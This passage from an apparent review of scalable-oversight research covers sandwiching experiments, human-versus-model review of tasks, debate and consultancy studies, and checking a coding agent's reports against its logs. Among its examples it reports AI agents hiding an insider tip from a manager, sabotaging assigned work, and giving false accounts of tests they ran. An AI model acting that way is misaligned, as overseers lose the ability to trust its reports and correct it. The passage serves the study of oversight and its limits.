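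Models have since overtaken the outsiders by a wide margin. GPT-4 scored 39% when the test came out. By September 2026, the best result on Vals AI's *GPQA Diamond* (2026) was 95.45%, by Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview. Vals AI had by then stopped testing new models because the leading scores were so close to the maximum. Diamond is a subset of 198 questions that the specialists answered correctly and most of the outsiders got wrong, so the human scores on the full set are not a fair comparison. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026), other people tried 88 of the Diamond questions. Individuals answered 38.3% correctly and a majority vote got 44.3%, while the small model GPT-5-mini scored 68.2%.

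A score of 95.45% means nine wrong answers out of 198. A reviewer who caught three of the nine would do better than approving everything only if they rejected fewer than three of the 189 correct answers. GPQA has lost most of its value for sandwiching because the gap between the model and a perfect expert is now small.

### When research makes people surer of a wrong answer

In their main experiment, Recchia and colleagues gave people an AI's answer and time to research it. They hired 106 freelancers in the United Kingdom who had done well on a short trial version. Each worked through 48 two-choice questions over several weeks, for $17.50 a question. The questions covered contract law, the law of evidence, surgery and translation into Lojban.

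For each question, participants first estimated how likely each answer was to be correct. They then read GPT-4's answer and reasoning, knowing that GPT-4 was usually but not always right, and revised their estimates. After about 20 minutes of web research without AI tools, they gave their final estimates. One group also received six research questions from GPT-4 meant to help them test its answer, such as what a particular Lojban verb means.

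Ten more people did the research without seeing any AI answer. The researchers recruited them separately instead of assigning them at random, so comparisons with this group are only rough.

| What people had | Average accuracy | Standard deviation between people |
|---|---|---|
| Web research and GPT-4's answer | 74% | 4 points |
| Web research, GPT-4's answer and its research questions | 73% | 6 points |
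| Web research only | 73% | 12 points |
| GPT-4's answer, always accepted | 75% | None |

People who spent twenty minutes researching each question were no more accurate than GPT-4 alone. GPT-4 got 36 of the 48 questions right and 12 wrong, so a person who scored 74% must have rejected about as many right answers as they fixed wrong ones. Someone who fixed four of the 12 errors, for example, must also have rejected four or five right answers.

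When GPT-4 had answered a question correctly, participants trusted its answer more after reading it, and more again after doing research intended to test it. When GPT-4 had answered incorrectly, reading the answer and researching it still increased their trust on average, though by less.

Their written comments help explain why. Many looked for something that contradicted GPT-4, found nothing and took this as support. One wrote of a legal question, "I had no choice but to lean towards the answer AI provided." A wrong answer can also contain many true statements, so someone who checks several of them will feel reassured, even though the mistake is in a step they did not check. Recchia and colleagues call this *confirmation bias*, the tendency to look for and favour evidence for what one already believes.

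The research questions did not help people avoid this. When GPT-4 was wrong, people with the questions moved towards its answer just as much as people without them, but when it was right, they moved towards it less.

One reason is that the questions were mediocre. Specialists reviewed the questions that accompanied GPT-4's 12 wrong answers and judged that only 39% were likely to lead a non-expert towards the right answer. Even among those GPT-4 had marked as high priority, only 55% were. A model that gets a problem wrong may also fail to identify which of its claims need checking.

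Effort may also have mattered. Among the first 67 participants, those with the research questions did slightly but significantly worse than those without. The researchers then offered later participants $15 for every correct answer and stopped asking them to fill the full 20 minutes. In this smaller group, the research questions made no clear difference, but confidence in wrong answers still rose after research, even with the payment.

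Scores varied much more among the ten people who saw no AI answer. Two scored 90% and 88%, higher than all 106 people who had seen GPT-4's answers, and two others scored 50% and 58%. Seeing the answer seems to have drawn nearly everyone towards GPT-4's own score, which would raise weak researchers' scores and lower those of strong ones. This remains a hypothesis, because the group was so small and people weren't randomly assigned, but it is one reason to have some reviewers work out their own answer before they see the AI's.

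Their average of 73% on two-choice questions is what people would score if they knew 46% of the answers and guessed the rest. Searching therefore helped much more here than on GPQA. Lojban has dictionaries and legal rules are written down, whereas GPQA was designed to exclude questions that anyone could answer by looking something up.

### How much the challenge takes away from Bowman's result

Bowman and colleagues presented their experiment only as a proof of concept, though their results might seem to support a stronger claim. They wanted to show that tasks suitable for such experiments existed and that people could get useful help from an unreliable model. They called plain conversation a trivial starting point and wrote that their results did not justify using it to oversee more capable systems. They also pointed out that showing participants the correct answer after each question removed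 one of the main difficulties of real oversight, knowing when a method is reliable enough to trust.

Recchia's experiments do not contradict that proof of concept. They used questions people knew very little about and a model that was right three times out of four, so the participants had less to contribute. Bowman's participants had 100 questions to learn from about how the model behaved, whereas those in Recchia's preliminary experiment had four. The QuALITY result still holds, since nobody could have known the stories in advance.

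The 2026 paper is also more cautious than the preprint. It says that its negative results cover only simple methods and two-choice questions, and that they are little evidence about whether better methods could work. It calls on researchers to compare any new method with simply deferring to the model. Bowman's participants did do better on MMLU than they would have by deferring, but apparently this was partly because they knew things that their model didn't and today's models do.

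When the model made expertise errors, participants did better than the model if they already knew the answer, if the model contradicted itself, or if it gave them a quotation they could find in the text. Contradictions and quotations can make an expertise error visible to a lay reader. A more consistent model would contradict itself less often, and according to the preprint, looking for contradictions would fail against a model that is consistently wrong or competently deceptive. Checkable evidence should remain useful as models improve, provided the reviewer can judge whether it settles the question.

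### Errors for which no expert has the answer

Some researchers have begun to use sandwiching to prevent errors instead of catching them. *Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight* (Zhou, Xi and colleagues, 2026) tests a system meant to help people with no software experience specify a website before a model builds it. The system breaks the job into small choices, and the user can answer that they don't know or don't care. Specifications written by Gemini 2.5 Pro met 55% of the intended requirements with this system, compared with 36% after an ordinary conversation. Another model played the user in most of these tests. The method may stop a model from building the wrong thing, but it would not help a user notice a security hole in the finished code.

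Hidden-information errors are harder to study with sandwiching, because experts can't identify them through expertise alone. Experts can grade exam answers using their own knowledge, but they need more than a coding agent's summary to check whether it ran its tests as claimed. If they saw only the summary, they would be as likely as the non-experts to accept a false claim, and researchers would mistakenly count the two groups' agreement as a success.

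Experimenters can get around this by keeping the agent's log themselves, letting non-experts question the agent about its work, and using the log to grade the non-experts' conclusions. Such an experiment would show whether questioning exposes a false report. None of the experiments described here did this, and their catch rates can't be used to estimate how often questioning would work, because an agent that keeps to a simple false story may never contradict itself.

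QuALITY comes closest, because the participants had not read the story and the model had the whole text. But the story was on their screens, so they could look for any quotation the model produced. Without the text, they could not have told a real quotation from an invented one.

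## One group of reviewers on eight kinds of task

Bowman's and Recchia's experiments covered a few subjects each, with different models and different ways of recruiting people, so they cannot show which kinds of error people catch best. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, by Shi, Christ and colleagues, allows a more direct comparison. The researchers recruited 416 people from one online pool and tested them on eight kinds of task. They compared the participants with two models, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash, on the same 3,957 questions.

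Three people answered each question without help, three others answered it with one form of AI help, and three more with another, for a total of 35,613 answers. The researchers treated each group of three as a "committee" and used its most common answer. For the models, they used the most common answer from five attempts.

### Scores and guessing

The raw scores are hard to compare because some questions are much easier to guess than others. The last column below rescales each score so that guessing scores 0 and a perfect score is 100.

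| What people had to decide | Form of answer | Score from guessing | Unaided committee | Rescaled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whether a household robot should carry out a task or refuse | Two options | 50% | 84.7% | 69 |
| The answer to a factual question | Free text | About 0% | 80.4% | 80 |
| Which of four statements about a culture are true | Four true-or-false judgements, all of which must be right | 6% | 71.0% | 69 |
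| Whether an AI agent behaved suspiciously | Yes or no | 50% | About 61% | 22 |
| Whether an assistant's last message is deceptive | Yes or no | 50% | 46.9% | −6 |
| Which of two replies a user preferred | Two options | 50% | 46.1% | −8 |
| The answer to a hard reasoning puzzle | Free text, often with few plausible answers | About 17% | 39.9% | 28 |
| Whether a situation calls for treating two social groups differently | Three options | 33% | 37.9% | 7 |

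These scores cover the 3,163 questions that the researchers did not reserve for tuning their methods. People did well above chance on the reasoning puzzles but no better than a coin toss on the deceptive messages, even though their scores on the puzzles were lower.

Voting helped on some tasks but not others. Single raters averaged 71.2% on factual questions and 60.2% on cultural ones, and committees of three scored 9 and 11 points higher. The committees gained one point on deceptive messages and nothing on group differences. A vote removes mistakes that only one of the three people makes, but it can't help much when most people make the same mistake or are guessing.

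### What people had to notice

The household tasks come from *SafeAgentBench* (Yin, Pang and colleagues, 2024), a set built to test whether robots controlled by language models refuse dangerous instructions, such as putting eggs in the microwave and turning it on. Most of the set consists of 300 hazardous tasks and 300 similar but safe ones. Spotting the danger takes only ordinary experience of kitchens, so a model's decision to go ahead is close to a surface error.

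Unaided committees refused 89.7% of the hazardous tasks that spelled out the objects and actions. They refused 48 that Sonnet accepted, while Sonnet refused only two that they accepted. They were also more cautious than Sonnet in general, refusing 15 safe tasks that it accepted, while it refused one that they accepted. Their lead over Gemini on hazardous tasks was smaller. They refused 20 that Gemini accepted, and Gemini refused eight that they accepted. The committees and Gemini were about equally good at accepting safe tasks.

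The factual questions often require several steps. One asks for a Danish film director born exactly 24 years after a certain Danish singer-songwriter and 60 years after a certain Danish film producer. *The FACTS Leaderboard* (Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025) introduced these questions to test models that can search the web. The instructions to raters did not say whether they could search, and nobody recorded whether they did. Scoring 80.4% from memory would be remarkable, so many raters probably looked things up, in which case the score measures how well they research a question.

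Cultural questions are about things locals know, such as what Singaporeans use to reserve seats (packets of tissues). In *CulturalBench*, by Chiu, Jiang and colleagues (2024), people from the relevant region scored 92.4%, about 21 points above the committees. A missed cultural error is therefore an expertise error, but the experts are ordinary residents.

Reviewers could have caught some of the models' cultural mistakes without knowing the culture, by counting how many statements a model marked as true. In 93% of the questions, exactly one of the four statements was true. When Sonnet and the committee disagreed and Sonnet had marked more than one statement as true, the committee was right 96 times and Sonnet 23 times. When they disagreed and Sonnet had marked exactly one, Sonnet was right 133 times and the committee 20 times. Counting would have helped reviewers decide which of Sonnet's answers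 to doubt only because the test has this regular pattern.

The questions about social groups follow a framework from Wang, Phan and colleagues (2025), in *Fairness through Difference Awareness*. They point out that equal treatment is sometimes the wrong answer. For example, compulsory military service in the United States applies to men and not to women. Shi's team wrote new questions of this kind from legislation and medical sources. Committees of people without legal or medical training scored 37.9%, little better than guessing, while Gemini scored 72.4% and Sonnet 84.5%. Only 58 of these questions were scored, so the committees' result could easily be ten points too high or too low.

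The reasoning puzzles are of five types from *BIG-Bench Extra Hard*, by Kazemi, Fatemi and colleagues (2025). People had to work out who is lying, what caused an event, whom a pronoun refers to, which online comments are sarcastic and which cartoon caption is funniest. Guessing scores 38% on the questions about causes but only 5.5% on the puzzles about liars, so the average of 17% is only a rough baseline.

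### Deception, sabotage and missing context

In the deception task, people read a conversation or a record of an agent's work and judged whether the assistant's final message was deceptive. Some records show an AI trading agent that receives an insider tip, buys shares and then reports to its manager. The report is deceptive if it hides the tip.

Committees called such reports deceptive less often than the models did. Sonnet wrongly flagged 31 honest reports that the committees cleared, and the committees wrongly flagged two that Sonnet cleared. Sonnet also caught four deceptive reports that the committees missed, while the committees caught none that Sonnet missed. The pattern was the same with Gemini, with counts of 21 and 3 for honest reports and 4 and 0 for deceptive ones.

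The committees therefore made 29 fewer false accusations than Sonnet but missed four more deceptions. Their errors would do less harm overall unless a missed deception is more than about seven times as harmful as a false accusation. Across the whole deception task, people and Sonnet scored almost the same, so Sonnet must have done better on the other kinds of deception.

In the sabotage task, people read long records of an AI agent's work and decided whether it had done anything suspicious besides its assigned job. The evidence was in the record, mixed in with many routine steps. The committees scored about 61%, Sonnet 68.9% and Gemini 71.7%. At least one answer in the answer key is doubtful. The researchers reread a record in which people had apparently trusted a model's false alarm, and found the misconduct the model had described. The key seems to have recorded whether the sabotage succeeded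 rather than whether the agent behaved suspiciously.

The preference task had a more basic problem because Shi's raters didn't see the earlier conversation. They had to predict which replies people had chosen as their favorites when talking with a model in *AttuneBench*, by Lubrano, Sayed and colleagues (2026).

In one case, a user asked about harmful effects of music. Both replies made the same four points, but one ended by asking whether these resembled what the user had seen in a film. The user preferred that reply. Sonnet's explanation called the question about the film out of place, and Gemini's called it irrelevant or invented. The film may well have come up earlier in the conversation, but neither the raters nor the models could check. Their supposed mistake may have been a reasonable judgement based on incomplete information.

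### Accuracy where the model is wrong

Across all 3,957 questions, unaided committees were right on 62.5% and Sonnet on 65.3%. They often failed on different questions. Only the committees were right on 12.7% of the questions, and only Sonnet was right on 15.5%. Someone who always knew which of the two to believe would have scored 78.0%.

People were also a more useful check on Sonnet than a second model was. On seven of the eight tasks, unaided committees corrected more of Sonnet's errors than Gemini did, although Gemini was slightly more accurate overall. The two models tended to fail on the same questions.

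As in the sandwiching experiments, overall accuracy can hide how many of the model's errors people correct. If *M* is the share of questions the model gets right, *R* people's accuracy on those questions and *W* their accuracy on the rest, then

overall accuracy = *M* × *R* + (1 − *M*) × *W*.

People who copied every answer would match the model's overall accuracy, with *R* at 100% and *W* at zero. For oversight, *W* matters most, and it fell sharply when people had AI help:

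| Committee | Accuracy where the model was right (*R*) | Accuracy where the model was wrong (*W*) | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaided, compared with Sonnet | 76% | 36.7% | 62.5% |
| With help from Sonnet | 84% | 20.6% | 61.7% |
| Unaided, compared with Gemini | 78% | 36.2% | 62.5% |
| With help from Gemini | 89% | 21.8% | 64.5% |

Sonnet got about 1,370 questions wrong. Unaided committees answered about 500 of these correctly, and committees with Sonnet's help about 280.

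*W* only approximates a catch rate, because people answered the questions themselves instead of judging a model's answer, and the unaided raters never saw that answer. *W* leaves out cases where a reviewer could tell that an answer is wrong without knowing the right one. But someone who guesses on a yes-or-no question will be right about half the time when the model is wrong, and *W* includes those guesses even though the person noticed no error.

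With those reservations, we can treat *W* as a catch rate and 100% − *R* as a false-alarm rate. *d′* then falls from about 0.4 to 0.2 with Sonnet's help and stays between 0.4 and 0.5 with Gemini's. Gemini's help seems mainly to have made people more willing to agree with the model, whereas Sonnet's also made them worse at telling the model's right answers from its wrong ones.

The models were wrong about a third of the time because the researchers chose tasks that are hard for models. They kept only tasks on which a trial model scored below 70%, and they most often rejected a task because models were already too good at it. The trial model scored 95.8% on one rejected task, finding backdoors in code. Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash were also not their makers' strongest models. Errors could be much harder for people to correct on tasks where models rarely fail.

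### Two forms of help

For the first form of help, Sonnet listed up to three likely answers, each with a short supporting argument. People saw the answers in random order, without Sonnet's ranking or confidence. The researchers hoped that seeing alternatives would help people notice when Sonnet's top-ranked answer was wrong.

For the second, Gemini divided each question into smaller ones. It answered each of these several times and measured its confidence by how often its answers agreed. It filled in the high-confidence answers, which people could change, and left the others for them to fill in. Gemini then either split up whatever was still unresolved or combined the answers into a final response for the person to review.

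| Task | Unaided | With Sonnet's answers | Sonnet alone | With Gemini's subtasks | Gemini alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Household robot | 84.7% | 82.6% | 78.3% | 84.1% | 83.6% |
| Factual questions | 80.4% | 53.3% | 81.2% | 76.7% | 89.2% |
| Cultural knowledge | 71.0% | 71.6% | 72.8% | 72.8% | 67.0% |
| Suspicious agent | About 61% | 66.0% | 68.9% | 71.7% | 71.7% |
| Deceptive message | 46.9% | 42.0% | 46.6% | 48.0% | 42.6% |
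| Preferred reply | 46.1% | 50.2% | 53.4% | 44.7% | 48.8% |
| Hard reasoning | 39.9% | 41.6% | 49.2% | 48.3% | 47.1% |
| Group differences | 37.9% | 69.0% | 84.5% | 72.4% | 72.4% |

On seven of the eight tasks, people who saw Sonnet's answers scored lower than Sonnet alone, although some of the gaps are small enough to be due to chance. Seeing Sonnet's answers raised people's scores most on the group differences task, where they knew least, but they would still have scored higher by accepting all of its answers.

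The fall on factual questions probably happened because the models could not search the web while helping people. Sonnet and Gemini could search when the researchers tested them alone on the factual and cultural questions. When helping people, Sonnet offered answers from memory to questions designed for a search engine, and people apparently chose among those answers when they might have found the right one themselves. This is evidence against help from a model without access to the sources, but it is only weak evidence about help from a model with access.

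People still tended to choose Sonnet's top-ranked answer when the ranking was hidden. When that answer was wrong but the right answer was also listed, only 11% of people who chose a listed answer chose the right one in the deception task, and 16% in the preference task. Choosing at random between the two options would have given 50%.

The arguments themselves probably revealed the ranking. In one conversation, an assistant answers a question about eating disorders as if the user were male, then says it has no information about the user's gender. All three unaided raters called this deceptive, each within 50 seconds. Sonnet wrote a firm argument that the last message was truthful, but for the right answer it wrote only that "one could argue" that the earlier reply had implied a gender. Two of the three people who read these arguments chose the wrong answer.

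Gemini's subtasks often left people with nothing to work out. In the cultural task, Gemini had filled in 96% of the subtask answers, and 86.5% of sessions had no blanks. For the two replies about music, it had already answered that one contained an irrelevant reference and that the other was better overall. All three people agreed with Gemini, whereas all three unaided raters had chosen the reply that the user preferred.

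Both forms of help also made people worse at what they had done best, which was refusing clearly described hazardous household tasks. They refused 89.7% of these tasks without help, 84.9% with Gemini's subtasks and 81.2% with Sonnet's answers. They also accepted more of the safe tasks when they had help, so the help made them more permissive in general.

### How far to trust the fall

The researchers ran the unaided and assisted conditions as separate studies and have no record of assigning people to them at random, so differences between the groups could explain part of the fall from 36.7% to 20.6%. Some groups were also small. On household tasks, 11 people gave all the unaided answers, about 175 each, so a few unusually careful people could have raised that score.

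The researchers also defined "model wrong" by the answer a model gave on its own, which sometimes differed from the advice people saw. In the question about the Danish director, Gemini's own answer was right, but its subtasks started the three raters from different facts, and each rater ended up with a different wrong director. In such cases, the help failed for reasons unrelated to deference.

An earlier experiment from the same line of research, reported in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, found a milder effect. People saw a model's two most likely answers to the questions on which it was least confident. Their accuracy rose by 17.4 points when the model was right and by 5.3 points when it was wrong, though the smaller rise could be due to chance. Perhaps a model's arguments mislead people less when its confidence is low. Both experiments fit Jain's finding that evidence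 without a verdict is safer than a verdict with reasons, but neither tested giving people evidence without a verdict.

The earlier experiment also tried subtasks, and they failed completely on deception. The model divided up the subject of a conversation, such as gardening advice, and included no subtask on whether the assistant was behaving suspiciously. Shi's team therefore had Gemini state the overall aim and explain how each subtask served it. Scores on suspicious agents rose to exactly Gemini's own score, but on deceptive messages people still did no better than chance.

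### Choosing which answers people should check

A company could save effort by having people check only the answers a model is unsure about. Shi and colleagues tested this approach on 260 combinations of task, model, form of help and confidence measure. Even with the best rule for each combination, the result was on average 0.3 points worse than using the person or the model alone, whichever was more accurate.

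This approach fails when a model is consistently wrong. On hazardous household tasks, it missed 39 of Sonnet's errors that people could have corrected, because Sonnet gave the same wrong answer in all five attempts. For Gemini, it missed 18. The researchers also asked another model to decide from the question alone whether a person should answer it. Across the household, deception and sabotage tasks, both approaches missed about 59% of the errors that people could have corrected. On the other five tasks, they missed only 3% to 4%.

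## Experiments in which the judge cannot see the evidence

Bowman's participants could read the story while they questioned the model about it. Without the story, a wrong answer becomes a hidden-information error, because a false account of the plot can be as coherent as a true one. Someone who reads a coding agent's summary without its log has much the same problem.

### A story that only the advisers have read

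Most of these experiments use questions about science-fiction stories from the QuALITY dataset. The judge sees a question with two answers, the correct one and a tempting wrong one. The stories are invented, so general knowledge is almost no help.

In *consultancy*, one adviser who has read the story argues for one answer, and the judge can ask questions. The experimenters choose the adviser's side at random, so the adviser defends the wrong answer half the time, and a judge who always agrees scores 50%. In *debate*, two advisers who have read the story defend opposite answers and can attack each other's claims.

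In the later experiments, advisers can also quote from the story. A program marks a quotation as genuine if it matches the text word for word. Without this check, an adviser arguing for the wrong answer could make up a plot in which it was right.

### Short written arguments

*Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022) describes an early version in which the judges, 194 online workers, could see the story, but for only 90 seconds. Some saw only the story. Others also saw short passages that hired writers had picked to support each answer, and a further condition added the writers' arguments.

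The passages helped judges, but adding the arguments did not. On the questions with the most tempting wrong answers, about half of the total, judges were right 68.0% of the time with the story alone, 73.3% with the passages and 71.7% with passages and arguments. The order was the same on the other questions. In a follow-up survey of 91 workers, nearly a quarter said they distrusted the arguments and ignored them.

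The arguments might have failed because neither writer could answer the other. *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022) therefore added a round of counter-arguments and gave judges up to five minutes. The 16 judges, who were the better-performing half of a trial group, were right 74.8% of the time with the story and passages, and 72.2% when they also read the arguments and counter-arguments. This difference could be due to chance.

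One exchange from this experiment shows how a genuine quotation can mislead. In the story, an alien ship has captured some people, and the question is what the ship mainly cares about. The correct answer is delivering them unharmed to its masters, and the wrong answer has bounty hunters in place of the masters. The writer defending the wrong answer quoted the ship's statement that its masters would be displeased if the passengers arrived damaged, and argued that bounty hunters typically make such demands. The opposing writer replied that the story never mentions bounty hunters.

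No quotation can prove that the story never mentions bounty hunters. But a judge in a debate can reason that if it did, the opposing debater would have quoted the passage. A judge with only one adviser can infer much less when the adviser doesn't quote such a passage, because nobody else is there to point it out.

### Debates between people

Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023), in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, hid the whole story from the judge. Nineteen people, 12 of them undergraduates from New York University's debating team, took turns as advisers and judges. Judges could continue for as many rounds as they liked but lost a few points for each extra one. In 91% of debates, the judge's opening estimate was between 45% and 55%, so unaided judges were close to guessing.

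The researchers collected 250 sessions with human advisers and 163 in which GPT-4 played the advisers.

| Advisers | Judge's accuracy in consultancy | Judge's accuracy in debate |
|---|---|---|
| People | 74% | 84% |
| GPT-4 | 80% | 78% |

Michael and colleagues estimate that even someone with the whole story would score only about 92.5%, because some questions are ambiguous or have a wrong answer key. Judges of human debates scored within nine points of that, although the debaters revealed only 3.5% of the story on average. Debate's ten-point advantage over consultancy is barely statistically significant. The researchers also introduced consultancy partway through the study, so the two conditions had somewhat different participants.

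Judges responded very differently to human and AI consultants, which the consultancy scores alone don't show. Human consultants arguing for the wrong answer deceived the judge 40% of the time, so the catch rate was 60%. Combined with the overall score of 74%, this implies a false-alarm rate of about 12%. With GPT-4 as consultant, the catch rate was 87% and the false-alarm rate was 26%. GPT-4 argued poorly for wrong answers, which helped judges catch them, but judges often remained suspicious when it argued for the right answer.

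In 52% of the human consultancies that judges got wrong, they had failed to get the decisive evidence from a dishonest adviser. In the debates they got wrong, the most common problem (46%) was that the honest debater had not used important evidence. Judges also stopped a quarter of these debates after one round, before either side could reply.

### Debates between models

*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) used more persuasive AI advisers. For each turn, GPT-4-Turbo wrote 16 versions of its argument, and the judge saw the one that a model rated most persuasive. The researchers recruited 30 people, trained them and kept the 21 who agreed most with the others and gave the best explanations. In the main test, these judges made 953 decisions on 47 questions.

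| Judge | No help | Consultancy | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 60% | 78% | 88% |
| Language model | 48% | 54% | 76% |

People who could read the story scored at least 89% on comparable questions, so debate brought judges close to the accuracy they could have reached by reading it themselves. The 60% for people without help comes from a separate test of 24 questions that may have been easier or harder. The debate judges were also a selected group with weeks of practice.

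The judges had a fairly good sense of when to trust their own verdicts. When they read finished debate transcripts, they were at least 75% confident on 65% of the questions and were right on 94% of those. If their overall accuracy was 88%, they were right on about 77% of the rest. An organisation could use these confidence ratings to decide which verdicts to check again.

In consultancy, 74% of wrong decisions involved a judge who could not get the key evidence from a dishonest adviser. Khan and colleagues explain that questioning often failed because, when an adviser produces no contrary passage, the judge cannot tell whether none exists or the adviser is hiding it.

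### Quotations, rounds and opposing sides

Khan and colleagues also used a model as judge to test how much the quotations contributed. Accuracy fell when advisers could only argue. It was highest when they could only quote, because any free text gave the side with the wrong answer more ways to mislead. Parrish likewise found that passages helped people but arguments did not.

Some of the rise from 60% to 88% among human judges, perhaps most of it, may come from reading the right few sentences of the story. The judges with no help saw no quotations, and no group of people saw quotations without arguments. Of the 16 judges who answered a questionnaire, 81% said they relied mostly on the quotations.

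The number of rounds seems to matter less. Khan's model judges became no more accurate in longer debates, and letting human judges question the debaters did not help either. In tests with code and logic problems, *When does debate help a weak judge?* attributes most of the benefit to the critic's first message, and removing the rebuttals changed little. These results do not mean that a judge should stop at the first plausible claim, as some of Michael's judges did. After one opening statement from each side, a judge has read both cases, but neither side has had a chance to expose the other's false claims.

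Hearing both sides helps even if the advisers never respond to each other. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) compared debate with "double consultancy", in which the judge reads a separate case for each answer. With a model as judge, the results were:

| Format | Easier questions | Harder questions |
|---|---|---|
| One consultant | 73.5% | 56.7% |
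| Two separate consultants | 82.2% | 62.0% |
| Debate | 82.5% | 65.7% |

On the easier questions, nearly all the benefit came from adding the second case. On the harder ones, letting the advisers respond to each other added almost four points.

The skill of the advisers also helps explain the differences between studies. In Michael's experiment, 35% of the text GPT-4 quoted in debates had already appeared in the same debate, compared with 3% for human debaters. Repeating quotations leaves the judge with less evidence. Khan's debaters were better at choosing evidence, though poor choices by the honest side still contributed to 67% of the judges' wrong decisions.

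### More persuasive advisers

Greater skill has opposite effects in the two formats. In consultancy, let *R* be the share of cases in which the judge agrees with an adviser who is right, and *W* the share in which the judge agrees with one who is wrong. With half the advisers on each side,

accuracy = ½ × *R* + ½ × (1 − *W*).

If *R* is 90% and *W* is 30%, accuracy is 80%. If advisers become more persuasive, so that *R* rises to 94% and *W* rises to 50%, accuracy falls to 72%. When advisers always persuade the judge, accuracy is 50% and the catch rate is zero.

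Khan and colleagues observed this pattern with model judges. As they selected for more persuasive arguments, consultants improved more when arguing for wrong answers than for right ones, and the judges' accuracy fell. The researchers suggest that the models had already learned to argue well for correct answers, which left more room for selection to improve their arguments for wrong ones. In debate, the same selection raised accuracy because the debater with the correct answer improved more than its opponent.

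Experiments with human judges partly support this. When Khan and colleagues replaced GPT-4-Turbo with two less persuasive models, the consultants misled people less, but people also judged the debates less accurately. Michael's experiment found a similar pattern. Judges were more accurate with skilled human advisers than with GPT-4 in debate (84% vs. 78%) and less accurate in consultancy (74% vs. 80%), although neither difference is statistically significant.

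A strong debater arguing for the wrong answer could still find a tactic that these advisers did not. Michael and colleagues acknowledge that the high accuracy they report may partly reflect mistakes by dishonest debaters.

### Missing facts and missing skill

In all the hidden-story experiments, the judges read English as well as the advisers did and lacked only the text. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, tested whether debate also helps a judge who has all the facts but less ability. No people took part. Four models of different strength judged nine tasks, with 128 questions each, and the strongest, Gemini Pro 1.5, also played the advisers.

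Debate beat consultancy throughout, but the comparison with no help depended on what the judge lacked:

| What the judge lacked | Debate compared with no help |
|---|---|
| An article that only the advisers could read | Better for every judge except the weakest |
| Ability, on questions in mathematics, logic, science and general knowledge | Slightly better or no different for the two middle judges, worse for the weakest |

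On the second kind of question, the strongest model did worse when judging debates between copies of itself than when answering alone. The debaters had no information that the judge lacked, and one of them always argued for the wrong answer.

This difference makes sense because a judge can immediately use a fact quoted from a hidden article, but an argument about a hard physics problem leaves them with more physics to assess. If the argument is obfuscated, even the opponent may be unable to find the mistake.

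On the tasks with a hidden article, every judge, even a weak one, did best when it could read the article itself instead of relying on advisers.

Human experiments without a hidden text have found smaller benefits than Khan did. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026), 507 people judged claims about unfamiliar scientific and technological developments, such as "mirror life". Claude Opus 4.5 played the advisers. The researchers arranged for about half of the judges to start with a mistaken belief about the topic, so accuracy before the debate could be below 50%.

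| Format | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|
| Consultancy | 51.3% | 48.8% |
| Debate | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| Debate, then a vote weighted by confidence | 45.8% | 65.3% |

The improvement with debate is statistically significant, but the judges were still wrong 42% of the time. The final nine-point gap between debate and consultancy could be due to chance, since the percentages suggest there were only about 90 judges in one group and 80 in the other. Combining several judges' verdicts helped more than letting them discuss the question. After a debate, judges were right 63.0% of the time before group discussion and 62.2% afterwards.

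*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) tested how well people with either mainstream or sceptical beliefs judged claims about COVID-19. Debate led to significantly more accurate judgements than consultancy, with human judges reaching 70.1% accuracy. People with mainstream beliefs benefited most, and their accuracy improved by 15.2%. Debate may therefore help least where the judge's existing beliefs are most likely to be wrong. Michael's experiment avoided this problem because its judges had no strong opinions about the plots of old science-fiction stories.

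### An agent's account of its own work

*Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) points out that a person deciding whether to accept one model's answer is usually in the position of a judge in consultancy. Someone reviewing a coding agent's report is in this position, because the agent is the only adviser and has seen evidence that the reviewer has not. But consultancy experiments assign the adviser a false answer to defend half the time. Nobody does this to a coding agent, and most of its claims may be true.

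When most reports are true, false alarms can outnumber the false reports that reviewers catch. Suppose reviewers of agent reports did as well as Michael's judges did with human consultants, catching 60% of false reports and wrongly doubting 12% of true ones. If 10 of 100 reports were false, they would catch 6 and wrongly doubt about 11 of the 90 true ones. Reviewers who expect most reports to be true would probably raise fewer false alarms but also catch fewer false reports.

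Kenton and colleagues tested something closer to this in "open consultancy", where the adviser argues for the answer it would choose itself. On the tasks with a hidden article, the adviser chose correctly 88% of the time. The judges were as convinced by its wrong choices as by its right ones, so their catch rate was about the same as their false-alarm rate and their *d′* was close to zero. When an opponent argued the other side, judges caught far more of the wrong choices, but they also rejected some more of the right ones. Human judges might do better than these models, but they would lack the same evidence.

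*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) tested whether people learn from experience which AI advisers to trust, using conversations about science, logic and probability puzzles. When people learned the correct answer after each conversation, they came to follow an adviser with a record of good advice 67% of the time and one with a record of bad advice 21% of the time. Without that feedback, the adviser that had always been wrong persuaded them 48% of the time and the one that had always been right 38%. People who review agent reports often get no such feedback, but someone could provide it by checking a sample of reports against the logs and telling reviewers what they had missed.

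An agent's log can serve the same purpose as the hidden story in these experiments. An agent that claims to have run the tests could be required to quote the command and its output, and a program could confirm that both appear in the log. An honest agent can do this easily, so a report without the quotation would be a warning sign. The check works only if separate software records the log and the agent cannot alter it. Otherwise the log could be false, and the reviewer would face the same problem as in the example of the diamond and the tampered camera.

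A confirmed excerpt can also be true and still leave out what matters:

| Missing evidence | What a confirmed excerpt establishes | What it may leave out |
|---|---|---|
| Log of commands | The agent ran this command and got this output | A later failure, or an edit made after the test |
| Test run | The program passed these tests at that time | Cases that the tests do not cover |
| The model's written reasoning | The model wrote these words while working | Anything that influenced the answer but that the model did not write down |

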